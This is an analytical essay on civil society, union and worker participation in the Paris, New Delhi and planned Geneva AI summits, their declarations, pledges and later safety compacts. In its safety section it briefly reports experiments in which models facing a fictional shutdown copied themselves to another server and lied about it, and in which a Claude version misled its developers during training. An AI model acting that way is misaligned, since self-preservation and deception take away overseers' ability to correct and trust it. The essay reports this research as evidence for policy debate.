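| Future of work | Almost 40 representatives of governments, unions, employers, business and research |
| Innovation and culture | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries |
| Trust in AI | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies |
| Global governance | 70 states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups |

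Civil society outnumbered companies in the trust group, whose subject was closest to that of the Bletchley Park summit. It had a smaller place in the governance group. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, who chaired that group for India and France, counted 52 members, including 10 civil society organisations and 7 technology companies. They wrote that governance did not necessarily mean regulation. The chairs decided not to publish the group's review of existing initiatives because they could not check what each organisation had declared about its own work.

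Civil society's share of the guests is hard to compare with its share at the earlier summits. The French Presidency expected over a thousand representatives of "private sector and civil society" and did not separate the two. The term "civil society" was also used as loosely as before. *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025), by Creative Commons, which attended the summit, counts major philanthropic foundations as part of the civil society contingent.

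Less than a week before the summit opened, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) complained that nobody yet knew which organisations would take part in the discussions, or on what terms. It argued that governments usually consult civil society but listen only after deciding. The late guest list at Bletchley Park had drawn a similar complaint, though hundreds of groups had already spent months in preparatory meetings for Paris.

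The change was clearest for unions. On 10 February the French labour ministry held a day-long conference across the Seine from the Grand Palais and streamed it on YouTube. The programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (French Ministry of Labour, 2025), lists Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) on a panel with the French labour minister and the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It also lists the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and five French union confederations in a debate with employers. At the summit itself, Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union spoke on the future of work. The ITUC, the ETUC and UNI had signed the 2023 open letter.

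The ministry also scheduled 70 minutes on algorithmic management and recruitment, the subject of the TUC's bill. No earlier summit had treated this topic separately. But the listed speakers came from the OECD, the staffing company Adecco and France's public employment service. The audience therefore heard about an employer survey, and from two organisations that use AI in recruitment, before the unions' main debate later in the day.

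### What the public asked for

Macron's government also consulted the public, which neither previous host had done on this scale. Five bodies ran the consultation: Make.org, a French company that organises online participation; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; France's National Digital Council; and institutes at the École normale supérieure and Sciences Po, two Paris universities.

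The results of the online part appeared as *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good* (2024), whose web page lists the consultancy Capgemini and the insurer AXA among the supporters. Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, 11,661 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes. The organisers accepted 502 of the proposals, grouped similar ones and classed an idea as popular if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour. Unlike the People's Panel in London, the participants were not a balanced sample, since anyone could join, and they had no experts to question.

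Participants' views on work were less convenient for governments than the usual promises of training. Popular ideas included preventing widespread job losses and giving real protection to people whose work AI changes. Participants were divided over general retraining programmes, including some premised on certain jobs disappearing. They also favoured restricting AI in particular fields, including recruitment. These conclusions rest on few proposals (eight on job losses), though many more people voted on them.

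Another popular idea, drawn from 34 proposals, was to monitor AI's spread and keep it under human control. Some of the proposals expressed a fear of losing that control, summed up in the phrase "control AI before it controls us". The summit's organisers did not put loss of control on the agenda. Participants had in effect asked the summit to address some of what Bletchley Park had covered, as well as work.

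The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that the experts wanted ways for civil society and the Global South to take a meaningful part in governing AI. They also proposed an international task force on disruption to the labour market, a report card on companies' commitments and clear thresholds for oversight. The organisers passed the results to the summit's working groups. Governments later agreed to a network for studying AI and work, a weaker version of the task force, but the leaders' statement contains no report card or thresholds.

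### What was agreed on work

The leaders' statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has six priorities. One is to encourage uses of AI that shape "the future of work and labour markets" for the better. To that end, governments backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, training and workplaces. They hoped AI would improve productivity, skills, working conditions and "social dialogue", meaning talks and negotiation between employers, unions and governments. This was as close as any summit's main text had yet come to giving unions a role.

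The leaders still did not commit any government to changing the law on dismissal, surveillance or automated hiring. They mentioned human rights and gender equality but not bias, which the leaders and ministers in Seoul had also left out. They also wrote that they were discussing AI and energy at a summit for the first time, though the ministers in Seoul had already discussed environmental damage and low-power chips.

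Of the work initiatives, the observatories have produced the most. By January 2026 the ILO and the OECD were operating the network, according to *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026). One of its members is a smaller network of research centres in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland. Kumar, who leads that project, found much more research on individual workers' stress, trust and satisfaction than on how their experience changed over time or depended on power within an organisation. The centres study real uses of AI at work and try to include employees who are not managers. The British member is the Institute for the Future of Work, one of the AI Fringe's partners in 2023.

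The French government reviewed the network's first year at another conference, on 11 February 2026. The programme, Ministères Sociaux's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), scheduled officials from Germany, Britain, Italy and Brazil to report their observatories' findings. The ITUC, UNI and the same five French confederations were also due to speak. The network has therefore lasted, and unions still have a place in the discussion around it. However, its job is to produce evidence, and employees cannot appeal to the observatories against decisions made by software.

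The employers' promises were more specific. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), companies undertook to promote talks with workers' representatives when they adopt, use and assess AI, including through collective bargaining. They also promised to:

- support training, and help unions build up their own expertise on AI
- protect workers from the risks of algorithmic management, such as the misuse of digital surveillance
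- prevent AI from introducing bias into recruitment
- require AI suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages, for people who prepare data

The last promise covers the workers who were absent from the talks at Bletchley Park, an absence Chinasa Okolo had criticised. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* welcomes the pledge and notes that the organisation's guidelines had informed it. The clearest documented influence on the pledge therefore came from an organisation that had attended the 2023 summit and was satisfied with it, though unions wanted the same protection.

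More than 70 employers signed the pledge, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). Hoffman commended them but said it was "not a replacement for regulation". A company that breaks the pledge faces no penalty. An international working group was to propose indicators by September 2025, so that companies could assess themselves and present their collective results at the 2026 G7 summit in France. Neither the indicators nor the results appear to have been published by late 2026.

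The G7's labour ministers returned to AI at their 2026 meeting, where they relied in their joint text on the action plan for AI at work that they had adopted in 2024, before the Paris summit. TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD, wanted more from the meeting as a whole. In *Labour 7 calls on G7 leaders to back joint proposals*, its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, urged ministers to turn the work of unions and employers into "firm commitments", including a plan to strengthen collective bargaining.

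### Current AI

The public-interest theme attracted the most money. On the summit's second day, the French government launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million to pay for datasets, open-source tools and other shared resources. Its backers included the governments of France, Germany, Chile, India, Kenya and Nigeria, philanthropic organisations such as the Omidyar Group and the McGovern Foundation, and the software company Salesforce. The foundation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Bouverot had planned for governments to provide half the money, with companies and philanthropists supplying a quarter each.

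This was the closest any summit had come to what the equity group at the AI and Society Forum had wanted, which was open models and computing power as a basic utility. Leaders also promised in their statement to avoid "market concentration", the danger that Amba Kak had described to Sunak's guests. With access to good public data, a hospital or university doesn't have to buy everything from a large company. But people also need a way to challenge an AI system that treats them unfairly, whoever owns the data, and Current AI does not provide one.

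The foundation was also small compared with the summit's commercial announcements. Current AI's initial funding was less than half of one per cent of the nearly €110 billion that Macron said private investors had pledged for AI in France. Ayah Bdeir, who had worked on open-source AI at Mozilla, later became the foundation's chief executive. It is unclear how much of the $400 million had reached projects by late 2026, or whether the foundation was on track to meet its larger target.

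### Why France widened the agenda

The French organisers came closer than the South Koreans to answering the criticism of Bletchley Park. In July 2024 Bouverot told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that she wanted to make sure the summit was "not only a conversation for the happy few". She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to citizens around the world. Shortly before the summit, she told another interviewer that France was broadening the conversation compared with Bletchley Park. She said she was happy that the global debate had moved towards AI's tangible effects, but did not claim that France had changed it.

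The French Presidency made a similar point in writing. It placed the Bletchley Park summit among several initiatives that had created an "often insufficiently inclusive" landscape. This is the nearest thing to an official admission that the critics had been right about exclusion, but it referred first to countries. The Presidency pointed out that only seven states took part in all the main international AI initiatives and that 119 took part in none, then added that companies and civil society also needed a full role. Bouverot's "happy few" remark had the same emphasis, since she went on to talk about countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia that lacked their own AI industries.

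Neither Bouverot nor the French Presidency mentioned the open letter, and France had its own reasons for putting work on the agenda. In November 2021 the labour ministry and Inria, the national institute for computing research, had opened LaborIA, a laboratory on AI at work that involved unions and employers. In September 2023, six weeks before the letter, the French government had put an official of the CFDT union on its AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired. In the podcast she cited Germany's long tradition of high-level talks with unions and said that "you cannot do this transformation against the unions". That is an argument for inviting unions so that they will accept AI. The letter's signatories wanted the power to shape it, which would also oblige a government to change its plans when unions object.

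Industrial policy explains more of the summit's other changes. The French Presidency's press kit devotes several pages to the country's start-ups, engineers and nuclear electricity for data centres, and states an aim to make France and Europe leaders in AI. Bouverot explained the new name partly by saying that "safety" tended to focus attention on risks and so kept people from "being on the front foot". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes the same remark as a sign of the summit's new direction.

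France had taken this position well before it began planning the summit. In November 2023, the month of Bletchley Park, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Mistral, the French developer, also lobbied for softer rules. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, sat on the AI commission with the company's chief executive and Yann LeCun of Meta, a leading advocate of open models. *Introduction to French AI Policy* describes the commission's report as strongly in favour of open source and reflecting a fear of falling behind the United States. By July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had concluded that France was giving frontier risks a lower priority in order to promote its own vision of AI governance.

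Open-source companies gained from the public-interest theme because it gave a social purpose to something they already wanted. Philanthropists also had an advocate on the organising team in Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, who ran an AI programme within the Omidyar Group, one of Current AI's backers. This does not make the foundation a bad idea, but it had influential supporters who did not need the London critics to suggest it.

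The criticism of 2023 probably made France's changes easier to defend, because France could present a wider agenda as a correction. It is much less likely to have caused the specific measures on work, which grew out of French institutions and a longer international effort. The objectors had also never asked for safety to be given less priority, and France was more willing to widen the agenda than to take up the rules they wanted.

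### Critics outside the Grand Palais

On 10 February the French philosopher Éric Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, a short walk from the Grand Palais. Journalists, teachers, translators and others described what generative AI was doing to their professions. The organisers objected to the assumption that AI would inevitably spread and that society had to adapt. The five union confederations at the labour ministry had a place in the official programme, but the goal of that programme was widespread adoption.

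A few days earlier, a coalition called Hiatus had published a manifesto against the mass deployment of AI. Its members included La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a long-established human rights organisation. They linked AI to worse working conditions, damage to public services, surveillance and the environmental cost of data centres. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including some Hiatus members, had asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from using an algorithm that scores claimants to decide whom to investigate. Amnesty had criticised this kind of system in Britain and the Netherlands, and promises of public-interest AI did not settle the French case.

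More than 100 civil society groups from many countries also issued a joint statement asking governments to keep AI within environmental limits. Müller and Spielkamp, the two directors of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, gave the summit some credit on this subject. They wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate about making AI sustainable had entered international politics and was there to stay, but they asked in the title whether the summit had been "a missed opportunity".

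Unions approved of the pledge, but Hoffman told the summit that workers lacked confidence that employers would include them in decisions about AI, according to UNI Europa. She said the choice was either a wider gap between rich and poor or a say for workers. Manzi, quoted in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*, said that the outcomes of the change were "not predetermined". Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that attendees were unsure which of the competing aims for AI would prevail and saw no guarantee that it would benefit the whole of society.

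### The complaint about safety

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because he wanted it to give more attention to the risks of frontier AI. Unions and rights groups had used the same phrase about Bletchley Park for the opposite reason. Amodei expected AI systems to match the abilities of a large group of brilliant people by 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to deal with security risks, check companies' safety plans and prepare for economic disruption. This last concern overlapped with the unions' concern about jobs. As the head of a leading developer, he had an interest in how governments treated the industry, although he was asking for more scrutiny of it.

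Independent researchers agreed with him about the agenda. Stuart Russell, who had spoken next to Bletchley Park in 2023, said that people concerned about safety believed France had downgraded it. Andrea Miotti of Control AI thought the organisers were turning a safety summit into a French industry fair. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had hoped for better, and in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* he urged France to lead the world at a "big fork in the road". His institute backed GRASP, a platform launched the day before the summit to map major AI risks.

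Bouverot answered that there was no evidence that AI might escape human control. This claim was too strong even then. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research had reported experiments in which advanced models, faced with a fictional threat of being shut down, tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied about it. Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit, had shown a version of Claude misleading its developers during training. The tests were contrived, and the models could not really have escaped, but the results were still evidence about the risk. Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report had also come out less than two weeks before the leaders met.

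The leaders did little with this material. They praised the previous summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. Several of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had missed the deadline, but the Paris statement sets no consequences for them. It also does not include the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had hoped for.

Some commentators were pleased. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argues that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. On this view, the Paris summit returned governments to more useful work.

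According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, an account by a British defence think tank, the organisers relegated discussion of the safety report to a back room, but talk of present harms was also "notably muted". Investment was the main rival for leaders' attention. This weakens the idea, common on both sides in 2023, that a summit must neglect present harms to discuss catastrophe, or the reverse. The labour ministry spent a whole day discussing work without taking anything off the leaders' agenda, and the leaders could have discussed frontier risks for an hour without affecting the unions.

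### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The Canadian Prime Minister's page lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories of the statement. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives the number of countries as 61. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The American government published no detailed explanation for refusing the statement. In his speech on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry, and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. RUSI cites a report in The Times that American officials had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the environment and the UN,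 and those mentions may be why the Americans refused it. If the Times report is right, American pressure was another reason for the omission, though Bouverot had left loss of control off the agenda anyway.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesman said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. He also denied that Britain was following the Americans. His criticism of the text was fair, since its passages on governance and security are very general, but so was the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the refusal would damage the country's reputation on trustworthy AI. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, did not go to Paris, but his government signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cyber security.

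Neither government that declined to sign the statement publicly objected to its passages on work. Vance promised that American workers would be central to his administration's AI policy, which Partnership on AI noted with approval. So the passages on work did not keep the two governments from signing, though they were not enough to persuade them to sign.

### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as using AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child abuse.

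Kyle presented this as a sharper focus rather than a new direction. In technical terms that was largely true, because the institute had mainly tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities from the start. The change in the government's commitments mattered more. The government had cited the institute as its response to the views collected before Bletchley Park, and fifteen months later it withdrew the part of the remit closest to the critics' concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for the remit to grow, said it was deeply concerned.

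Nobody in government with access to unreleased models now had the job of checking them for discrimination before they reached the public. The institute has that access, but regulators such as the Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission do not. Ministers could argue that those regulators were still better placed to deal with bias, since they have legal powers over employers and public authorities that the institute lacks.

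The institute continued to address some questions about society. It kept the programme of grants for "systemic" safety that British campaigners had welcomed in Seoul, and Kumar lists it among the funders of the Institute for the Future of Work.

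## New Delhi, February 2026, and the plans for Geneva

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country and the first that people could attend without an invitation. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants. The programme emphasised skills, inclusion and the needs of poorer countries. But the hosts did not admit civil society groups on the day the leaders met, and governments agreed only to voluntary measures.

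### An open summit

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares the 600,000 in New Delhi with over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park. The comparison exaggerates the change because the Bletchley Park figure was the planned number of delegates at closed talks (about 150 came), whereas New Delhi was a public event with a trade exhibition of more than 300 exhibitors. Jeni Tennison, executive director of Connected by Data, complained in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* that students were "shipped in" to "boost engagement numbers". The growth in the number of governments is easier to interpret. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, compared with 28 at Bletchley Park.

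The organisers built the programme on three principles (people, planet and progress) and set up seven working groups. These covered economic growth, access to AI resources, inclusion, safety and trust, human capital, science, and resilience and efficiency.

Economists use "human capital" to mean the skills and knowledge that make people productive. A group with that name is more likely to ask what employees need to learn than what employers may do with software. The Paris summit had gone further on work, with union speakers and an employers' pledge on consulting staff. *India AI Summit*, a commentary by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, lists job losses in both the formal and informal economies among the subjects missing from New Delhi. The informal economy matters particularly in India, where most people work without a formal contract and have no employer who must retrain them.

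### The declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the summit's declaration, which opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". At first 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala later brought the total to 91. China signed, as did the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement.

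The text is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. That summary, The Pioneer and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) describe these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | Voluntary principles on retraining and a playbook on preparing the workforce, along with support for AI literacy and vocational training |
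| Inclusion | A voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge about AI that helps disadvantaged people |
| Access for poorer countries | A voluntary charter on affordable access to basic AI resources |
| Energy | Voluntary principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The charter could help a university or small company in a country with little computing power. But none of these measures would have given an explanation or a way to appeal to people in the Indian state of Telangana, where Amnesty International documented in 2024 that an automated system had excluded thousands from support with food, income and housing.

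Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, welcome the attention to poorer countries' access to AI, but write that the New Delhi Declaration falls short on human rights and has no means of tracking whether governments keep their voluntary commitments. The Bletchley Declaration, which critics had called too narrow, at least recognised a need to address human rights and bias. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". So many governments probably found the New Delhi text easier to sign because it imposed no obligations.

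### Attending and negotiating

Civil society groups had many ways to take part. The Indian government set up expert groups as well as the working groups, and officially recognised events that other organisations held beforehand. During the week, civil society sessions appeared in the main programme and at satellite events. Hickok and colleagues say this made more room, particularly for groups and researchers from developing countries. That partly addressed Vidushi Marda's 2023 complaint that the guests were mostly American and British.

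These opportunities had little connection with the leaders' decisions. Civil society could not attend on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives. That evening chief executives had a round table with government leaders. Critics pointed out that union leaders and human rights defenders had no equivalent. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups receive more and more invitations to speak but still have almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

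European officials could read at least the opening of the summit declaration before anyone knew how many countries would sign. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper with restricted circulation, contains a draft with a blank for the number of countries, and the draft's opening is almost identical to the final version's. A campaigner who spoke on a panel the week of the summit was too late to affect that opening.

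This is normal diplomatic practice. The working groups were the obvious route for outsiders who wanted to change the text beforehand. Hickok and colleagues found that the procedure for turning outside contributions into results was still undefined, so a working group member could not easily tell whether a proposal had advanced.

Unions seem to have gained less than rights groups and researchers. Tennison and the two articles on participation describe civil society's part in the New Delhi summit, but none mentions a trade union there.

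Tennison's organisation had helped to coordinate the open letter against the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but she now thinks that summit was the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies, and to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She calls it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but says the few civil society groups inside visibly influenced the chair's summary.

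Her judgement on commitments is generous, since the companies' testing arrangement was voluntary. Her point about contact with decision-makers is stronger, since Amba Kak spoke to Sunak's guests. The New Delhi summit admitted far more people but kept the leaders' meeting separate from them. A large public event can still be worth holding, for example because local groups can meet foreign officials and researchers without paying for a flight to Europe, but its size doesn't show how much say those groups have.

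### Complaints and parallel events

Erika Guevara Rosas of Amnesty International said that strong engagement by civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". This agrees with what Hickok and colleagues found if it is a complaint about influence, but it would be too sweeping as a claim about attendance, given the number of civil society sessions. In Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026), she also called the summits largely ineffective at securing binding protections and asked governments to give the public ways to help shape AI.

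According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups made the narrower complaint that the summit had not meaningfully used recommendations from grassroots organisations. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had signed the attendees' statement in 2023, objected to the dates, which coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan and kept some people away. She said this on what Alanoca and Okolo describe as the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

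Before the summit, the AI Now Institute had questioned whether groups like itself should go at all. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, it argued that the companies' and governments' formal undertakings covered a narrow range of future risks from advanced models and said much less about labour, competition and children's safety. Staying away has a cost too, because a host can then fill the programme with people who agree with it. Many critics settled on holding events nearby:

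- **The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium**, first held alongside the Paris summit, brought together campaigners, academics and practitioners who involve communities in the design of AI.
- **The Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance** drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Hickok and her co-authors' organisations, the Global Network Initiative and a centre at National Law University Delhi, ran it.
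- **A dialogue on public data systems** on 18 February discussed how governments could protect people's control over their data. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, organised it with the Australian government.

The last of these went slightly further than the Australian minister's side conversation at the AI and Society Forum in 2023. Alanoca and Okolo think such gatherings have become more formal places for people who work on AI ethics and safety, while the official summits have narrowed their focus. If so, the parallel events are providing some of what critics wanted from the summits, but without the governments that would have to act.

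The Indian government does not appear to have answered the rights groups point by point, and in its own account it emphasised scale. It kept the exhibition open for an extra day because of public demand, and in an official release it called the declaration's support a "broad-based global consensus". It also ran a campaign with the chipmaker Intel that in 24 hours collected 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly, a world record. Signing a pledge of this kind does not give members of the public a way to express their views.

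### How far anyone has measured participation

No published study appears to have measured civil society's participation in all four summits by a single method. Hickok and colleagues come closest, but their opinion article compares the summits' arrangements without counting seats, speakers or accepted proposals. They also campaign for wider participation and ran one of the parallel events. Their knowledge of how the summits work is valuable, but readers cannot tell from the article how much participation grew.

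In Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported what it called a rough keyword analysis of the New Delhi agenda. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main plenary sessions. The analysis shows how the organisers wanted to present the summit, but it is weaker evidence of what people discussed, since speakers at a session on inclusion might well talk about caste. The foundation also noted that relatively few Indian civil society groups took part, which it linked to shrinking freedom for human rights organisations in the country.

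The available figures are hard to compare:

| Summit | Participants | Access | Academia and civil society on the official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 people | By invitation | 46 of 120 entries |
| Seoul, 2024 | 50 listed governments and organisations | By invitation | 9 of 50 entries |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | By invitation | No comparable figure |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 recorded | Open to the public, except on 19 February | No comparable figure |

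Even complete lists would be only a partial answer. A better study would record which outside groups saw a draft declaration, how many spoke in front of ministers, and whether the final text included any of their proposals.

### India's own reasons

India had ample reason to choose these themes without prompting from London. As the first host from the Global South, it wanted AI to serve development, and it presented "middle powers" as an alternative to domination by American and Chinese companies. Affordable computing, local languages and training fit that aim. The investment announcements also suited India, which wanted to attract data centres and promote its own technology companies. The Internet Freedom Foundation complained that the agenda repeatedly presented the summit as an extension of Modi's personal "vision".

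The evidence that the critics of 2023 influenced New Delhi is thin by the tests applied to Seoul and Paris. Inclusion and skills were on the programme, but no known statement by the hosts connects them with the open letter or the attendees' statement. Tennison recalls the letter, the AI Fringe and the People's Panel in her article, but does not claim they influenced India. Like the hosts in Seoul, the Indian government used "inclusion" mainly to mean access to AI and its benefits, not a say over it.

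The link to Bletchley Park is clearer among the objectors. Okolo, Nelson, Tennison's organisation and AI Now had all criticised the 2023 summit, and they made much the same case about New Delhi. Indian groups also described their own experience of surveillance and shrinking civic freedom.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit.

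The office includes civil society among the participants. It also promises a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Other organisations can announce their own events on the summit's website. The office has not said how many places civil society will have, whether it will join the leaders' sessions, or how the consultations will inform a declaration.

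Switzerland began consulting on the Geneva summit almost fifteen months in advance. On 1 April 2026, two ambassadors helped to lead a round table in Zurich with people from government, universities, industry, civil society and international organisations. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports the findings, which the foundation prepared for a meeting in Bern later that month. The round table was by invitation only, but ICT4Peace says an open call for written contributions had brought in 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. This timetable gives outsiders far more opportunity to influence the summit than the British one did in 2023.

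Human rights have a less certain place in the plans. In November 2025, Switzerland's trade promotion agency wrote that they would be one focus of the summit (Switzerland Global Enterprise, *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027*, 2025). In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes at a United Nations meeting on AI (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He also wanted AI to be firmly anchored in human rights. The communications office's outline of August 2026 mentions trust and safety but not human rights or work.

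Rösti was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired that year, so his words were not a promise about the Geneva programme. He was more specific about developing countries, whose participation in AI would be one of the subjects Switzerland stressed in 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). This would continue India's emphasis, which the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider had praised in New Delhi (Schneider, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026).

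Business already has a role in the Geneva summit. The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, announces in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that it is an official partner and will hold a large side event. Rights groups and unions could reasonably ask for the same status.

Several critics of the New Delhi summit have made practical requests. Alanoca and Okolo want dates that suit people from different regions, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, and help with the cost of visiting Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Open attendance will matter less in Geneva than in New Delhi if a campaigner from Nairobi cannot get a visa or pay for a hotel. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions. They also criticise the lack of a permanent secretariat, which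 forces outside groups to start again with every host. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will hold the 2028 summit, so groups that want a say there may soon face a very different government.

Tennison hopes that Switzerland's experience of direct democracy will lead it to champion the public's voice. She warns that last-minute planning would spoil the opportunity, though the early consultations give some reason for optimism.

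### A request in Dublin

The Irish government planned an International AI Summit for 14 October 2026, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The event was separate from the series that began at Bletchley Park. On 17 April, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, a public body, asked the department responsible, in its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), to include experts in human rights and equality as speakers, panellists and participants.

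Deirdre Malone, the commission's director, welcomed the summit and offered to suggest speakers. She argued that innovation must not weaken transparency, accountability or rights, and asked for the programme to include a discussion of the value of effective regulation.

The commission is a state body with a formal role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act, which gave it a stronger claim to a place than most civil society campaigners have. Its request was also easier to grant than the open letter's call for "a powerful say", because it arrived six months before the event instead of two days and named roles that an organiser could fill. But panellists do not take part in negotiations, and the commission did not ask for a part in any decisions.

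### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

By November 2026 governments had returned to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, frontier AI risks, in smaller meetings. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives, researchers and other experts, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers dangerous misuse of frontier models and loss of human control.

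*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories. Three of the four civil society organisations work on AI safety: SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads. The fourth, Ifri, is a French foreign policy think tank. No union or human rights group is on the list, which stayed open to new signatories. A version that the Dutch government published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but has no civil society heading.

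The commitments in the text apply to "policy makers, researchers and developers". Civil society as such has no assigned task, though some groups could act as independent evaluators. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a shared public collection, which would let outside groups check some of companies' claims. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees and other whistleblowers with reasonable concerns about systemic risks.

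That protection is useful to an engineer who sees a laboratory ignore a dangerous test result, but it would probably not cover complaints about software that manages staff. The call did not fully satisfy the people most concerned about frontier risks either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, and notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk.

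Three weeks later Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement on AI that Britain would seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims:

- people can control AI and tell when it is going wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
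- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

The announcement gives no role to unions or civil society groups. It describes Burnham's conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a planned call to the head of OpenAI, but no meeting with anyone who represents workers or people affected by AI. Governments could hear from more than the companies before taking decisions. Burnham could answer that elected governments have a better mandate than any campaign, which is a good reason for them to take the decisions but doesn't prevent them from consulting more widely first.

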